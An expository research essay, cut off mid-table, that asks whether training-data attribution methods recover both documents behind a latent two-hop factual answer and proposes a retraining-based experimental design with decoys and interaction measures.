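# Whether attribution methods recover both documents behind a two-hop factual answer

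## Two-document answers and the methods that trace them

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and can then answer questions. Suppose that two documents in its training text read "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Someone asks the model "Where was Russ's spouse born?" and it replies "Showing", although no document it learned from states that answer. Researchers have methods for tracing a model's output back to its training text, but no published experiment seems to have reported whether they pick out both documents, only one or neither for an answer of this kind. The nearest evidence comes mostly from questions that a single document can answer.

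The names come from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in which Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) invented 693 such combinations of a person, a spouse and a birth city and trained models on them. They chose names that are single tokens in one model's tokenizer, which is probably why one city is called Showing.

### The chain and its conditions

In the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?", Russ is the subject, the entity that the question names. Hay is the bridge entity, which the model must supply, and Showing is the answer. The first-hop document, "Russ is married to Hay", leads from the subject to the bridge entity, and the second-hop document, "Hay was born in Showing", leads from the bridge entity to the answer. Together they are the premise documents, and a question that needs both is a composed question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers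 via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes the same structure as two chained mappings, one from a subject and a relation to a bridge entity, the other from a bridge entity and a relation to an answer.

The relevant two-hop answers are those where no training document contains both the subject and the answer, and neither the question nor the reply names the bridge entity.

The first half of that condition rules out a shortcut. If a third document read "Russ flew to Showing for a family birthday", the model could have learned a loose association between Russ and Showing and answered correctly without using Hay. The condition does not rule out lucky guesses, since a model that has learned to answer such questions with a city will sometimes name the right one.

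A latent two-hop answer is a correct reply with no written reasoning. If the model could write out its reasoning, it could write "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing", and an investigator could trace "Hay" to one document and "Showing" to the other as two ordinary lookups. With a latent answer, the investigator has only the word "Showing" to trace. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a parallel case with "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", where the model has to produce 1964 for Barack's wife although the query doesn't mention Michelle.

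### What attribution methods estimate

Training-data attribution scores each training document for its contribution to one particular output. The score is based on what the model would have output if it had not been trained on that document. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) builds this counterfactual into its definition, which compares the actual model with one trained on everything except the document in question. The question about Russ requires two such comparisons. Without the first-hop document, a model should have no basis for answering Showing rather than any other city. Without the second-hop document, it could still link Russ to Hay but would have no birthplace to give. If the model combines the two facts, removing either document should prevent it from answering correctly.

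Computing the counterfactual exactly requires retraining the model once for every document. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) call this infeasible for large language models. Practical methods therefore work from a single trained model, and understanding them requires a few ideas about how models learn.

A model contains many adjustable values called parameters. Its loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicted that text, and is lower the more probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training consists of computing gradients on documents and repeatedly adjusting the parameters by small amounts to reduce the loss. Developers usually train a model first on an enormous general corpus (pretraining)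 and then on a much smaller chosen set (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can teach a pair of invented facts to a model that already handles English, using relatively little compute.

Training on a document changes the model's parameters. If the change from "Hay was born in Showing" also lowers the loss on the reply "Showing" to the composed question, the document gets credit for that reply. This might happen because the document trains the model to produce the same word. It is much less clear that the change from "Russ is married to Hay" would lower that loss, because that document never mentions Showing. This accounts for much of the uncertainty about whether attribution methods can recover both documents.

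Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes the change in training as adding a copy of the document to the training set, while *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes it as a small increase in the document's weight. The estimate compares the document's gradient with the output's gradient and adjusts for curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Curvature matters because the same push shifts the parameters further where the loss surface is flat than where it bends sharply.

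TRAK also compares gradients. It first compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector by random projection, then corrects for directions that many training documents share, so that a document does not score highly just for resembling typical training text.

Retrieval scoring ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the question and answer, and makes no use of the model's training. It measures resemblance either through shared words, as in the standard formula BM25, or through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. It is a strong competitor to methods that look inside the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that BM25 has beaten influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks and lost to them on others. They attribute the conflict to benchmarks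 that differ in several properties at once.

### Supporting text, influential text and prompt text

"Recovering a document" can mean finding text that supports the answer, text that changed the model, or text that someone placed in the prompt. Researchers use "attribution" for all three, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Supporting text is text that a reader could use to check the answer. Worledge and colleagues call the search for it corroborative attribution and point out that it does not depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same reply from a different model. Retrieval scoring does not depend on the model either. Given the same question and reply, it would return the same ranking whether the model had learned both facts or had read neither and guessed.

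Neither premise document supports a two-hop answer alone, so "support" needs to be defined carefully. Worledge and colleagues list several possible tests. Exact match only checks whether the answer's words occur in the source. Any document that mentions Showing passes, including the second-hop document, but the first-hop document fails. Textual entailment requires the claim to follow from the source. Each document fails this test individually, and only the pair entails the answer, because "Hay was born in Showing" implies nothing about Russ's spouse without the fact that Russ and Hay are married. Worledge and colleagues allow for claims that need several sources and say that finding all of them may then matter, but their tests still evaluate one source at a time.

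Text is influential if it changed what the model says, whether or not it supports the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the gap between influence and support on single-fact questions, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million candidate sentences from Wikipedia. They scored how well each method found sentences that state the fact by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first such sentence, averaged over questions. A score of 1 would mean that such a sentence always ranked first. BM25 scored 0.592, and TrackStar, their own gradient-based method and a relative of TRAK, scored 0.365.

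The order reversed when they trained the model for one further step on a retrieved sentence and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's sentences raised it by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for the sentences that the dataset marks as stating the fact. Because the extra step comes at the end of training, these figures don't directly measure the effect of leaving a document out from the start. They are still evidence against the idea that the most supportive text is also the text that influences the model most.

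Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and inspected the ten most influential sentences for each of a set of simple facts. About 66% of these sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both, partly because sentences with a single entity are far more common. It is reasonable to count single-entity sentences as misses when checking attributions for single facts. In a two-hop test, however, the same rule would mark down exactly the documents that the test is meant to find. The composed fact links Russ to Showing, but the first-hop document names only Russ and the second-hop document names only Showing.

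Sindlinger and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that specific training examples carry the knowledge under study. They note that a model may instead acquire knowledge through composition, in which case filtering out examples cannot fully isolate it.

Prompt text needs separate treatment because it reaches the model only after training. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) study what they call context attribution by deleting parts of the prompt and measuring how the probability of the reply changes. This causal test takes relatively little compute because deleting a sentence from a prompt requires no retraining. It can also identify sentences that a search for supporting text would miss. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but deleting the misread sentence would still change it.

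However, the method does not trace answers to training documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that when a reply draws on knowledge from pretraining, context attribution should not assign the reply to any part of the prompt. The prompt for the composed question contains only the question, so a context method that works correctly would find neither premise document. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning that the model writes before it replies, but a latent two-hop answer has no written reasoning.

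This distinction is easy to miss because some prompt experiments closely resemble the case of Russ and Hay. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) gives models a first-hop and a second-hop document together in the prompt and divides the credit for the answer between them. The models often answered correctly without being able to name the bridge entity. In those cases, the first-hop document generally received a larger share of the credit than when the models could name it. This is encouraging if the concern is that attribution misses first-hop documents, but the models' parameters stayed fixed and both documents were in the prompt when they answered.

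*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that models handle the two situations very differently. It tested three large models on questions that combine two facts, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, every model answered all of the questions correctly. When the models had to rely on memory, they answered only 37–64% correctly, even though each had first answered the single-fact questions correctly. Success at tracing prompt text is therefore little reason to expect success at tracing what a model learned in training.

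### Why one document is not enough

If a method ranks "Hay was born in Showing" first among thousands of documents and "Russ is married to Hay" somewhere in the middle, it has found where the string "Showing" came from but not why the model gave that string for Russ. The second-hop document would be just as relevant to the question "Where was Hay born?", and nothing in it distinguishes Russ from any other person in the training text. If the same corpus said that Ada is married to Bly and that Bly was born in Kestrel, the two marriage documents would determine that the answer is Showing for Russ and Kestrel for Ada, rather than the reverse.

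A high score for the second-hop document may mean even less than that. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a test with the invented sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The researchers computed the influence of variants of this sentence as if each were training text. A variant with the order flipped, beginning with Zorald Pfaff, kept some influence. Deleting the phrase about the presidency from that variant left its influence unchanged, so the score had come from the name alone. By analogy, "Hay was born in Showing" could rank highly because it contains "Showing", and a decoy such as "Showing has a new railway station" might then rank about as well.

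A method can also find the first-hop document without the second. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema and answers Dutch. The passage that TrackStar ranked first does not mention his language but states that he was born in Amsterdam, and Chang and colleagues present it as a case of multi-step reasoning between a passage and an answer. This is perhaps the closest published example to a recovered first-hop document, but the passage also repeats his full name and mentions the Netherlands more than once, so matching names may partly explain its score. The other half of the reasoning, that people born in Amsterdam tend to speak Dutch, could have come from any of a great many documents, so nobody could say which second document should have appeared alongside the passage.

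### The order of the test

Invented facts remove that last difficulty, because the experimenter decides which documents state them. A test of whether attribution recovers both documents would then go through these steps:

1. Write the premise documents for many chains like that of Russ, Hay and Showing, together with decoy documents that share words with the question or answer but supply neither fact, and train a model on them.
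2. Confirm that the model combines the facts without written reasoning. This step can easily fail: Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts in separate documents, and all four answered the composed questions only at chance level.
3. Retrain without the first-hop document, without the second-hop document and without both, and record how far the loss on the correct answer rises each time. These measurements show which documents a good method ought to find.
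4. Rank all of the training documents singly with influence functions, TRAK and retrieval scoring, and count how often both premise documents come near the top for the same question.
5. Score the two documents as a pair. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that removing one document at a time tends to miss the effects of groups, and an answer that needs two facts at once is a likely place for such an effect.

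## Building the documents and checking that the model combines them

Writing the documents for a two-hop test is fairly simple, but getting a model to combine them is much harder, and most published attempts with two invented facts have failed. Nearly every change that helps a model combine two facts also makes it harder to tell which documents it learned them from.

### Writing one chain

Building the documents starts with choosing the names. *Position* (2025), a paper on merging separately trained sets of weights, uses three versions of a chain from a person to a spouse to the spouse's home. The first has invented people and places, the second has invented people and real places, and the third has real people and places in false relations, such as a chain from Barack Obama to Camila Alves to London. An attribution test needs the first version. London appears in a vast number of the documents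 in a model's general training data, and any of them may have made "London" a slightly more likely answer. False facts about real people add another problem, because training has to overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes models that correctly state a person's new country but still name the old country's head of state.

Even invented names must be chosen carefully. Balesni and colleagues chose single-token names, which conveniently make the whole answer one token, but "Hay" and "Showing" are also ordinary English words. If the experimenter mixes the planted documents with general text, a word-matching method will also retrieve unrelated passages, such as farming texts that mention hay. No name should contain another name from the same chain. Detkov and colleagues applied this rule to their real-world chains so that a model could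 not read the answer off the question.

Each fact then goes into its own document, worded in the order the question needs. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that training a model on "a is b" does not make it more likely to produce a when given b. A question that starts from Russ therefore needs "Russ is married to Hay", not "Hay is married to Russ".

Plain statements are safer than question-and-answer pairs. Balesni and colleagues trained on pairs, so their second-hop text begins "In which city was Hay born?", which is almost identical to the composed question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?". Their first-hop text, "Who is Russ married to?", shares little with the composed question except the name. With documents like these, retrieval scoring would find the second-hop document more easily than the first because its wording is closer to the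 question, regardless of how the model uses either document.

The number of paraphrases is a harder choice. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always answers in German, and then tested whether it could behave as the named chatbot would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, against about 2% before training. Paraphrasing the descriptions raised the score to 17%. Worked examples of other chatbots' tasks were not needed for this improvement, and they did not help without paraphrases. Balesni and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in their main experiment. In a later experiment they used no paraphrases and repeated the same sentences over several passes with a tuned learning rate, and the model still scored above 99% on the single facts.

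So there is no standard number of paraphrases per fact, and each extra one makes the effect of a single document harder to measure. If thirty documents say that Hay was born in Showing, deleting one leaves twenty-nine, and the measured effect of any one of them will be close to zero even if the fact is essential. Yu and colleagues made the number of documents per fact adjustable in their testbed for single facts, and a two-hop test should do the same. A sensible starting point is the smallest number at which the model can answer the single-fact question in a wording that wasn't in its training data. The experimenter should then remove and score all paraphrases of one fact together, as if they were one document.

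The training data must not contain the composed question about Russ. Versions with written reasoning are also excluded, because a worked answer would put Russ, Hay and Showing in one document. The data can include composed questions from other chains. Balesni and colleagues trained on the single facts from all 693 of their chains. For 450 of them, they also trained on the composed questions, with and without reasoning. They kept the composed questions from the other 243 for the test. With paraphrases, this came to 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

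After training, the experimenter asks the model "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?" as separate questions. If the model gets either one wrong, the experimenter discards the chain, because a failure on the composed question wouldn't show whether the model can combine facts.

### Decoys

Each chain also needs documents that a careless method would prefer to the right ones.

| Decoy document | Type | What a high rank would suggest |
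|---|---|---|
| "Pim was born in Showing." | Answer decoy | The method matches the answer's name |
| "Russ is allergic to walnuts." | Subject decoy | The method matches the subject's name |
| "In which city was Orla's dentist born? Tindle." | Format decoy | The method matches the question's wording |

The answer decoy differs from the second-hop document by one word. A method that can't rank "Hay was born in Showing" above "Pim was born in Showing" has identified the city but not the link through Hay. The subject decoy does the same job for the first-hop document. Both mention Russ, but only the first-hop document includes the name of the person he married. Yu and colleagues used a similar format decoy in their testbed, adding distractors in the same format as their test questions but with information irrelevant to every fact they asked about. In a two-hop test, the format decoy has to be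 about people and places outside all of the test chains.

For methods that use the model's gradients, it is worth adding a fourth type of document, which names the bridge entity in an irrelevant relation, such as "Hay plays the cello". Word matching on the question and answer cannot pick this document because neither contains "Hay". A gradient method might pick it if the model has represented Hay internally while answering. A high rank would then mean that the method had identified the bridge entity but not the fact about her birthplace.

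Decoys also affect the model's answers. Training on "Pim was born in Showing" probably makes the model slightly more likely to give Showing as anyone's birthplace, including that of Russ's spouse, and the format decoy trains the model to reply with a bare city name. A method that gives these documents modest scores may therefore be right, and only retraining can measure how much they contribute.

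### Two invented facts in separate documents

The premise documents can test attribution only if the model combines the facts in them. If it doesn't, its reply to the composed question doesn't depend on those documents, and a method that ranks both of them first is responding to their wording.

In the central study, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the mixture described above. The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on composed questions when they could write out their reasoning, but their accuracy was at chance when they could not.

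Balesni and colleagues checked whether the two open models had made progress too small to show up in accuracy. They compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled among the questions, and the two were nearly identical throughout training. The models therefore did not favour Showing for Russ over a city from another chain, even slightly. This matters for attribution because influence functions estimate changes in a continuous quantity such as loss, so they could in principle work on a preference too weak to change the top answer.

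They also tried to force the model to combine the two facts. They first trained the facts into different layers of the network, in the order the model would need them, and then added a training loss that rewarded the model for internally representing the bridge entity while it read the composed question. Neither method helped. The added loss fell to zero on the training chains, but the improvement did not carry over to other chains, so the models had learned to represent only the bridge entities from training.

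Berglund and colleagues earlier got a weak positive result from a similar setup. In their two-document experiment, one set of documents links an invented company to a chatbot ("Latent AI makes Pangolin") and another describes what the chatbot does ("Pangolin answers in German"). The prompt mentions only the company, so the model has to connect Latent AI to Pangolin, and Pangolin to German, to reply correctly. The experiment used seven chatbots, with two aliases for each chatbot and 300 paraphrases of each description. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Success was very uneven. For one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had used both documents.

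This setup is useful for testing attribution because the document describing the task shares no keywords with the prompt, so word matching should miss it. The drawback is that the answer is a behaviour rather than a name. A model can reply in German only because it read a great deal of German in pretraining, and all of that text could reasonably be counted as an influence on the answer.

The low score is also a problem because more of the right answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model combines the facts on a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c that a guess is right. Its accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)c, and the share of its right answers that are lucky is (1 − p)c/a. If the accuracy is 9% and the guessing rate is the 2% that an untrained GPT-3 scored, about one right answer in five is luck. No method could recover both documents for those answers, since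 the model did not use them, and the experimenter can't tell which answers they are.

### What the working setups cost

Balesni and colleagues did find conditions under which models answer composed questions without written reasoning. The simplest is to put both facts in one training document. Llama 3 8B Instruct then scored above chance. When unrelated text separated the two facts, its accuracy sometimes fell, but its loss stayed better than chance. However, this setup can't test whether a method recovers two documents, because one document contains Russ, Hay and Showing, and a method only has to return that document to succeed. Balesni and colleagues also suspect that training on such a document makes the subject directly predictive of the answer, in which case the model may not use Hay as an intermediate step.

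The more interesting setup combines an invented fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on sentences such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked for the release year or the creator of her favourite language. They built 17 sets of about 20 such facts, on subjects ranging from programming languages to countries of birth, and asked 63 kinds of question. The models could recall about 65% of the natural second facts and correctly answered about 20% of the composed questions. If all the correct answers came from questions whose second fact the models could recall, they combined the two facts in about 30% of those questions.

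Shi reports a similar rate for a different set of questions, in which the first fact was an edit about a real person and the second was one the model had already learned. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each had an accuracy of 0.30, although they recalled the edited facts almost perfectly and 86–91% of the second facts. On the same chains with the original facts, the models scored 0.51 to 0.54.

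These experiments work because the second fact is a natural one that the model learned in pretraining, but this also makes them unsuitable for testing whether attribution methods recover both documents. Nobody knows which pretraining documents taught Llama that Martin Odersky created Scala. There may be thousands, and removing them would mean finding them all and pretraining the model again. The experimenter knows the correct first-hop document and can retrain without it, but has no list of correct second-hop documents to compare with a method's ranking.

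A semi-invented chain allows only half of the test, but that half is still useful. Attribution seems more likely to miss the first-hop document, and the chain makes it possible to check for that document in a language model of realistic size. Reporting the result as recovery of both documents would be a mistake. The experiment of Balesni and colleagues also covers only one order, with the invented fact first. A natural first fact followed by an invented second one would cover the other order, but there is some reason to expect it to fail.

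Shi raised the accuracy further by adding a loss during fine-tuning that pulls the model's internal state at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards the original model's state when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on the composed questions rose from 0.30 to between 0.62 and 0.71, although the training included no composed questions. This was higher than the models' accuracy when using their own knowledge. Shi suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stores a new fact as a word to output, whereas the second step needs an entity that the model can look up facts about.

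This does not solve the problem for Russ and Hay, because the method needs an original model that already has a useful representation of the bridge entity. A model has one of Japan but presumably has none of Hay, who is invented. The extra loss also complicates the attribution. The training document now changes the model through both its words and the target state, and only the first is part of normal training. An influence function would have to include both terms, and its result would apply to a training procedure that developers do not use.

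Detkov and colleagues found that recent large models can also combine two natural facts. They tried to exclude shortcuts by dropping any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but a web page may still mention two entities together when Wikidata doesn't link them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Filters like these make it more credible that a model combines facts, but they don't identify the documents it learned the facts from.

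### Which text the second fact came from

Three studies that trained small models from scratch give largely consistent explanations of why two invented facts fail to combine, and these explanations raise a problem for attribution.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained transformers of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about invented people, each with 17 relations to other people. Training always included every fact as a single-fact question, together with ten composed questions for each single-fact question. They withheld composed questions in seven ways. When they withheld only complete questions, so that each half still appeared in some other composed question, the models answered correctly. When they withheld every composed question that used a particular first fact, or every one that used a particular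 second fact, the models did no better than guessing, even though training included that fact as a single-fact question.

Their explanation is that a transformer passes information through its layers only once. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" it has to look up Russ's spouse first and her birthplace in later layers, so it may need a second copy of the birthplace facts there. With N people and R relations among them, storing one set of facts takes about N × R × log₂N bits, storing two copies takes twice that, and memorising every two-hop answer separately takes N × R² × log₂N. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, this comes to roughly 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits.

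Johnston and colleagues compared such estimates with how much models of different sizes learned, using an earlier estimate that models store about 2 bits per parameter. The estimate based on two copies fitted best. They say this is not conclusive, because their own single-fact models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter and they found no clear sign of the bridge entity when they used trained probes to look for it inside the models.

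They also found that models trained with 4 relations per person instead of 17 memorised the composed answers one by one, hardly learned the single facts and failed on every withheld question. In any testbed, high accuracy on composed questions from the training set is therefore no evidence that the model combines facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used abstract symbols to represent 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts. They reserved 5% of the facts, which the model saw only on their own, and built 273,600 composed training examples from the rest. An ordinary eight-layer transformer learned to answer new composed questions when the second fact had appeared in other composed examples. After longer training, it could also answer questions whose first fact was reserved. When the second fact was reserved, accuracy stayed near chance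 however long they trained the model.

Johnston and colleagues found that the first fact, too, must have appeared in its position in some composed question, but Zhang and colleagues found that it need not. The difference might come from model size or from the data, and the success in Zhang and colleagues' study came late in training. The results with natural facts favour Zhang and colleagues, since Llama could use the new fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language even though that fact had never appeared in any composed question. It is plausible, though nobody has shown it, that ordinary facts about Scala work as second facts because pretraining text already uses them that way, in phrases like "the creator of the language that Twitter adopted". If so, models would probably have trouble combining a natural first fact with an invented second one.

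Suppose this account is right and an experimenter adds composed examples to make the test work. Suppose also that Hay is Tam's sister and the training text includes "In which city was Tam's sister born? Showing." This example names neither Russ nor Hay, so it breaks none of the conditions for a latent two-hop answer. But the model may well have learned from it the copy of Hay's birthplace that it uses to answer questions about Russ's spouse. "Hay was born in Showing" might then contribute little to the answer, and removing it might change nothing. A method that ranked the question about Tam's sister above that statement would be correct, but an experimenter who had declared the two plain statements to be the right documents would score it as a failure.

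*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), the third study, uses English sentences instead of symbols. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy among the others, and pretrained GPT-2 models on them. With biographies alone, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of composed ones, and models of 124 million to 774 million parameters did equally badly on the composed questions. The researchers then added composed text for half of the people. For people in this half whom they had kept out of fine-tuning, accuracy on composed questions reached 76% with the best mixture of formats, but for the other half it never rose above 2%.

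The 76% accuracy is little evidence that the model combines separate documents, which makes it less useful for an attribution test. The added text includes sentences that state the composed fact, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". That sentence is a single document from which the model could have learned the answer, and a good attribution method should rank it first. Having the subject and answer in one sentence does not seem to be enough by itself, because accuracy was still 2% when the researchers used only sentences that also name the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The half without composed text is the fair comparison, and its result is the same as for the invented facts of Balesni and colleagues.

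Zhang and colleagues also trained a looped model, which avoids this difficulty by passing its input through the same block of layers twice. The second lookup can then use the same stored facts as the first, so the model doesn't need a second copy. The looped models answered composed questions even when both facts were among the reserved ones. Accuracy on those questions was 0.84 for a GPT-style model and 0.54 for a Llama-style one on the symbolic data, and 0.66 and 0.62 respectively on English text derived from Wikidata. This setup gives the experimenter the complete training set and a model that combines two facts, each of which appeared in training only on its own.

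### A recommended design

The main test should use a looped model of this kind, trained from scratch, with the reserved facts as premise documents. The training set still includes composed examples built from other facts, since the model presumably needs them to learn how to answer such questions, but none of these examples contains either fact of a test chain. The models are small enough to retrain repeatedly. For comparison, Karmim and colleagues needed about eight hours on four H100 processors to pretrain a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

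Zhang and colleagues' symbolic data already contains decoys. Each subject has 19 other facts, which serve as subject decoys, and each answer is also the answer to about 19 other facts on average. Any given pair of relations appears in about seven composed training examples, so the question's format recurs too. The random construction also creates some accidental shortcuts. Each entity begins about 157 training items, so by a rough calculation the subject and answer of a test chain will occur together in some other item about 15% of the time. Dropping those chains leaves around 1,700 of the 1,987 test questions, and even the weakest looped model should answer about 900 of them correctly.

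The looped model has a serious drawback as a stand-in for an ordinary language model. Because it looks up both facts with the same weights, training on "Hay was born in Showing" directly changes the weights that the model uses for the second step of the composed question. Gradient-based methods may find this connection more easily than in an ordinary transformer, although nobody has tested this. A good result would show that these methods can recover both documents, but it would be a poor guide to how often they do so in deployed models.

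Two further runs help with this. One fine-tunes an ordinary model of about 8 billion parameters on invented first facts with natural second facts, as Balesni and colleagues did, and tests only whether attribution recovers the first-hop document. Some models of this size can hardly combine facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, with a problem of seven short sentences about three people's birth years. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. An experimenter should therefore first test the model with both facts in the prompt, and choose another model if the answers are poor.

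The other run is a control that deliberately repeats the failed experiment, with two invented facts in separate documents and an ordinary model that answers at chance. The chance-level answers show that the model doesn't combine the two premise documents, so any method that ranks both highly must be relying on shared names. The experimenter should discount that method's score on the main test.

No ranking should begin until the model in the main test has met a pass mark. The thresholds below are a matter of judgement, but each condition removes a particular way of being misled:

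1. The model answers at least 95% of the single-fact questions correctly, in forms that did not occur in training where the data allows it. Chains with a wrong answer to either question drop out.
2. On composed questions, the loss on the correct answers is clearly lower than the loss on answers shuffled among questions of the same type, in each of three training runs with different random seeds.
3. By the formula for lucky answers, at most 5% of the right answers are luck, and at least 200 right answers remain. At 200, a recovery rate near 50% carries a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.
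4. The answers follow the documents. In a second model, the experimenter exchanges the spouses of pairs of chains, so that Russ is married to Bly, who was born in Kestrel, and changes nothing else. The model should now answer Kestrel for Russ about as often as it answered Showing before, and should answer Showing no more often than a guess would.

The third condition is why we do not simply require high accuracy. A looped model that picks among 2,000 entities will almost never guess correctly, so it would meet the condition even at 54% accuracy. The 20% accuracy that Balesni and colleagues reached with natural second facts would meet it only if guessing succeeded about 1% of the time or less. That rate is plausible when the answer is the creator of a programming language, but much less plausible when it is a country or a decade.

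The experimenter should also record the model's wrong answers. Shi found that the fine-tuned models replied with the bridge entity itself in 25–56% of their errors on composed questions. If a model replies "Hay" when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it has used the first-hop document but not the second. Many such replies would mean that the second lookup is failing and that more paraphrases of the marriage fact will not fix it.

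## Measuring each document's effect by retraining and scoring recovery of the pair

A model that meets the pass mark combines facts, but its answers may not depend on the two premise documents that the experimenter planted. In the earlier example, it might have learned Hay's birthplace from a question about Tam's sister instead of from "Hay was born in Showing". Retraining without the premise documents can show whether the answers depend on them. The two documents also need to be removed together, because removing each one alone doesn't show how their effects combine.

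### The four training runs

The experimenter trains four models: one with both premise documents of a chain, one with only the first-hop document, one with only the second-hop document, and one with neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across many chains the model trained with both documents answers 80% of the composed questions correctly. The score is 4% with only the first-hop documents, 5% with only the second-hop documents, and 3% with neither.

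Removing the first-hop documents then lowers accuracy by 75 percentage points, removing the second-hop documents lowers it by 76, and removing both lowers it by 77. The two separate losses add up to 151 points, nearly twice the joint loss and more than the 80 points the model could lose. Each document helps very little without the other, so removing either one eliminates almost all of the accuracy, and adding the separate losses counts most of the same points twice.

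The interaction measures this overlap. It is the accuracy with both documents, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither: 80 − 4 − 5 + 3 = 74. If z₁ is 1 when the training data includes the first-hop documents and 0 when it doesn't, and z₂ does the same for the second-hop documents, then

accuracy = 3 + z₁ + 2z₂ + 74z₁z₂.

Removing the first-hop documents takes away the 1 and the 74, while removing the second-hop documents takes away the 2 and the 74. Removing both takes away all three terms, each only once.

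*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any number of documents, exactly one formula of this kind fits any given set of training outcomes. It also considers an idealised model that answers a question only if its training data includes every supporting fact. The highest-order term in that model's formula has one factor per hop, so for two hops it is z₁z₂. The invented numbers are close to this ideal. Real results will probably be messier, especially if the model can narrow down the answer from one fact alone.

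The size of the interaction also depends on the metric. Influence functions usually estimate changes in loss, which for a one-token answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the probabilities of "Showing" were 80%, 4%, 5% and 3%, the losses would be 0.22, 3.22, 3.00 and 3.51. The interaction would then be 2.48 out of a joint effect of 3.28, or 76%, compared with 96% for accuracy. It therefore makes sense to record both accuracy and loss, and to use loss when checking a method that estimates it.

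Retraining for one chain at a time would take far too long, since 400 chains with three removals each and ten repeats would require 12,000 runs. Four models can cover all the chains if the experimenter sorts the chains into four groups and rotates the conditions. In the first model, group A keeps both documents, B keeps only the first-hop documents, C keeps only the second-hop documents and D keeps neither. The conditions shift by one group in each subsequent model, so every chain goes through all four. Every model also has some intact chains, which the experimenter can use to check whether that run learned to combine facts at all.

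The rotation works only if the test chains share no facts. The symbolic data of Zhang and colleagues has 1,987 test questions built from about 2,000 reserved facts, so each fact appears in two questions on average. By a rough estimate, several hundred chains could still be chosen without overlap. With 400 chains, each rotated model would lack 400 of the 40,000 single facts, which seems unlikely to change its other behaviour much.

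A chain should count in the main test only if removing either document clearly hurts the model's answers to its composed question.

### Dividing the credit

One number per document is sometimes more convenient. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives each document its average gain over every order of adding the documents. Adding the first-hop documents first raises accuracy from 3% to 4%, and adding them second raises it from 5% to 80%, so their share is the average of 1 and 75 points, which is 38. The second-hop documents add 2 points if they go in first and 76 if they go in second, so their share is 39. The two shares add up to the joint loss of 77 points.

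These shares divide the credit reasonably, but they don't show how the documents' effects combine. The table below gives the accuracy in three invented cases.

| Documents in the training data | Both needed | Independent effects | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| First-hop only | 4 | 41 | 78 |
| Second-hop only | 5 | 42 | 79 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 |
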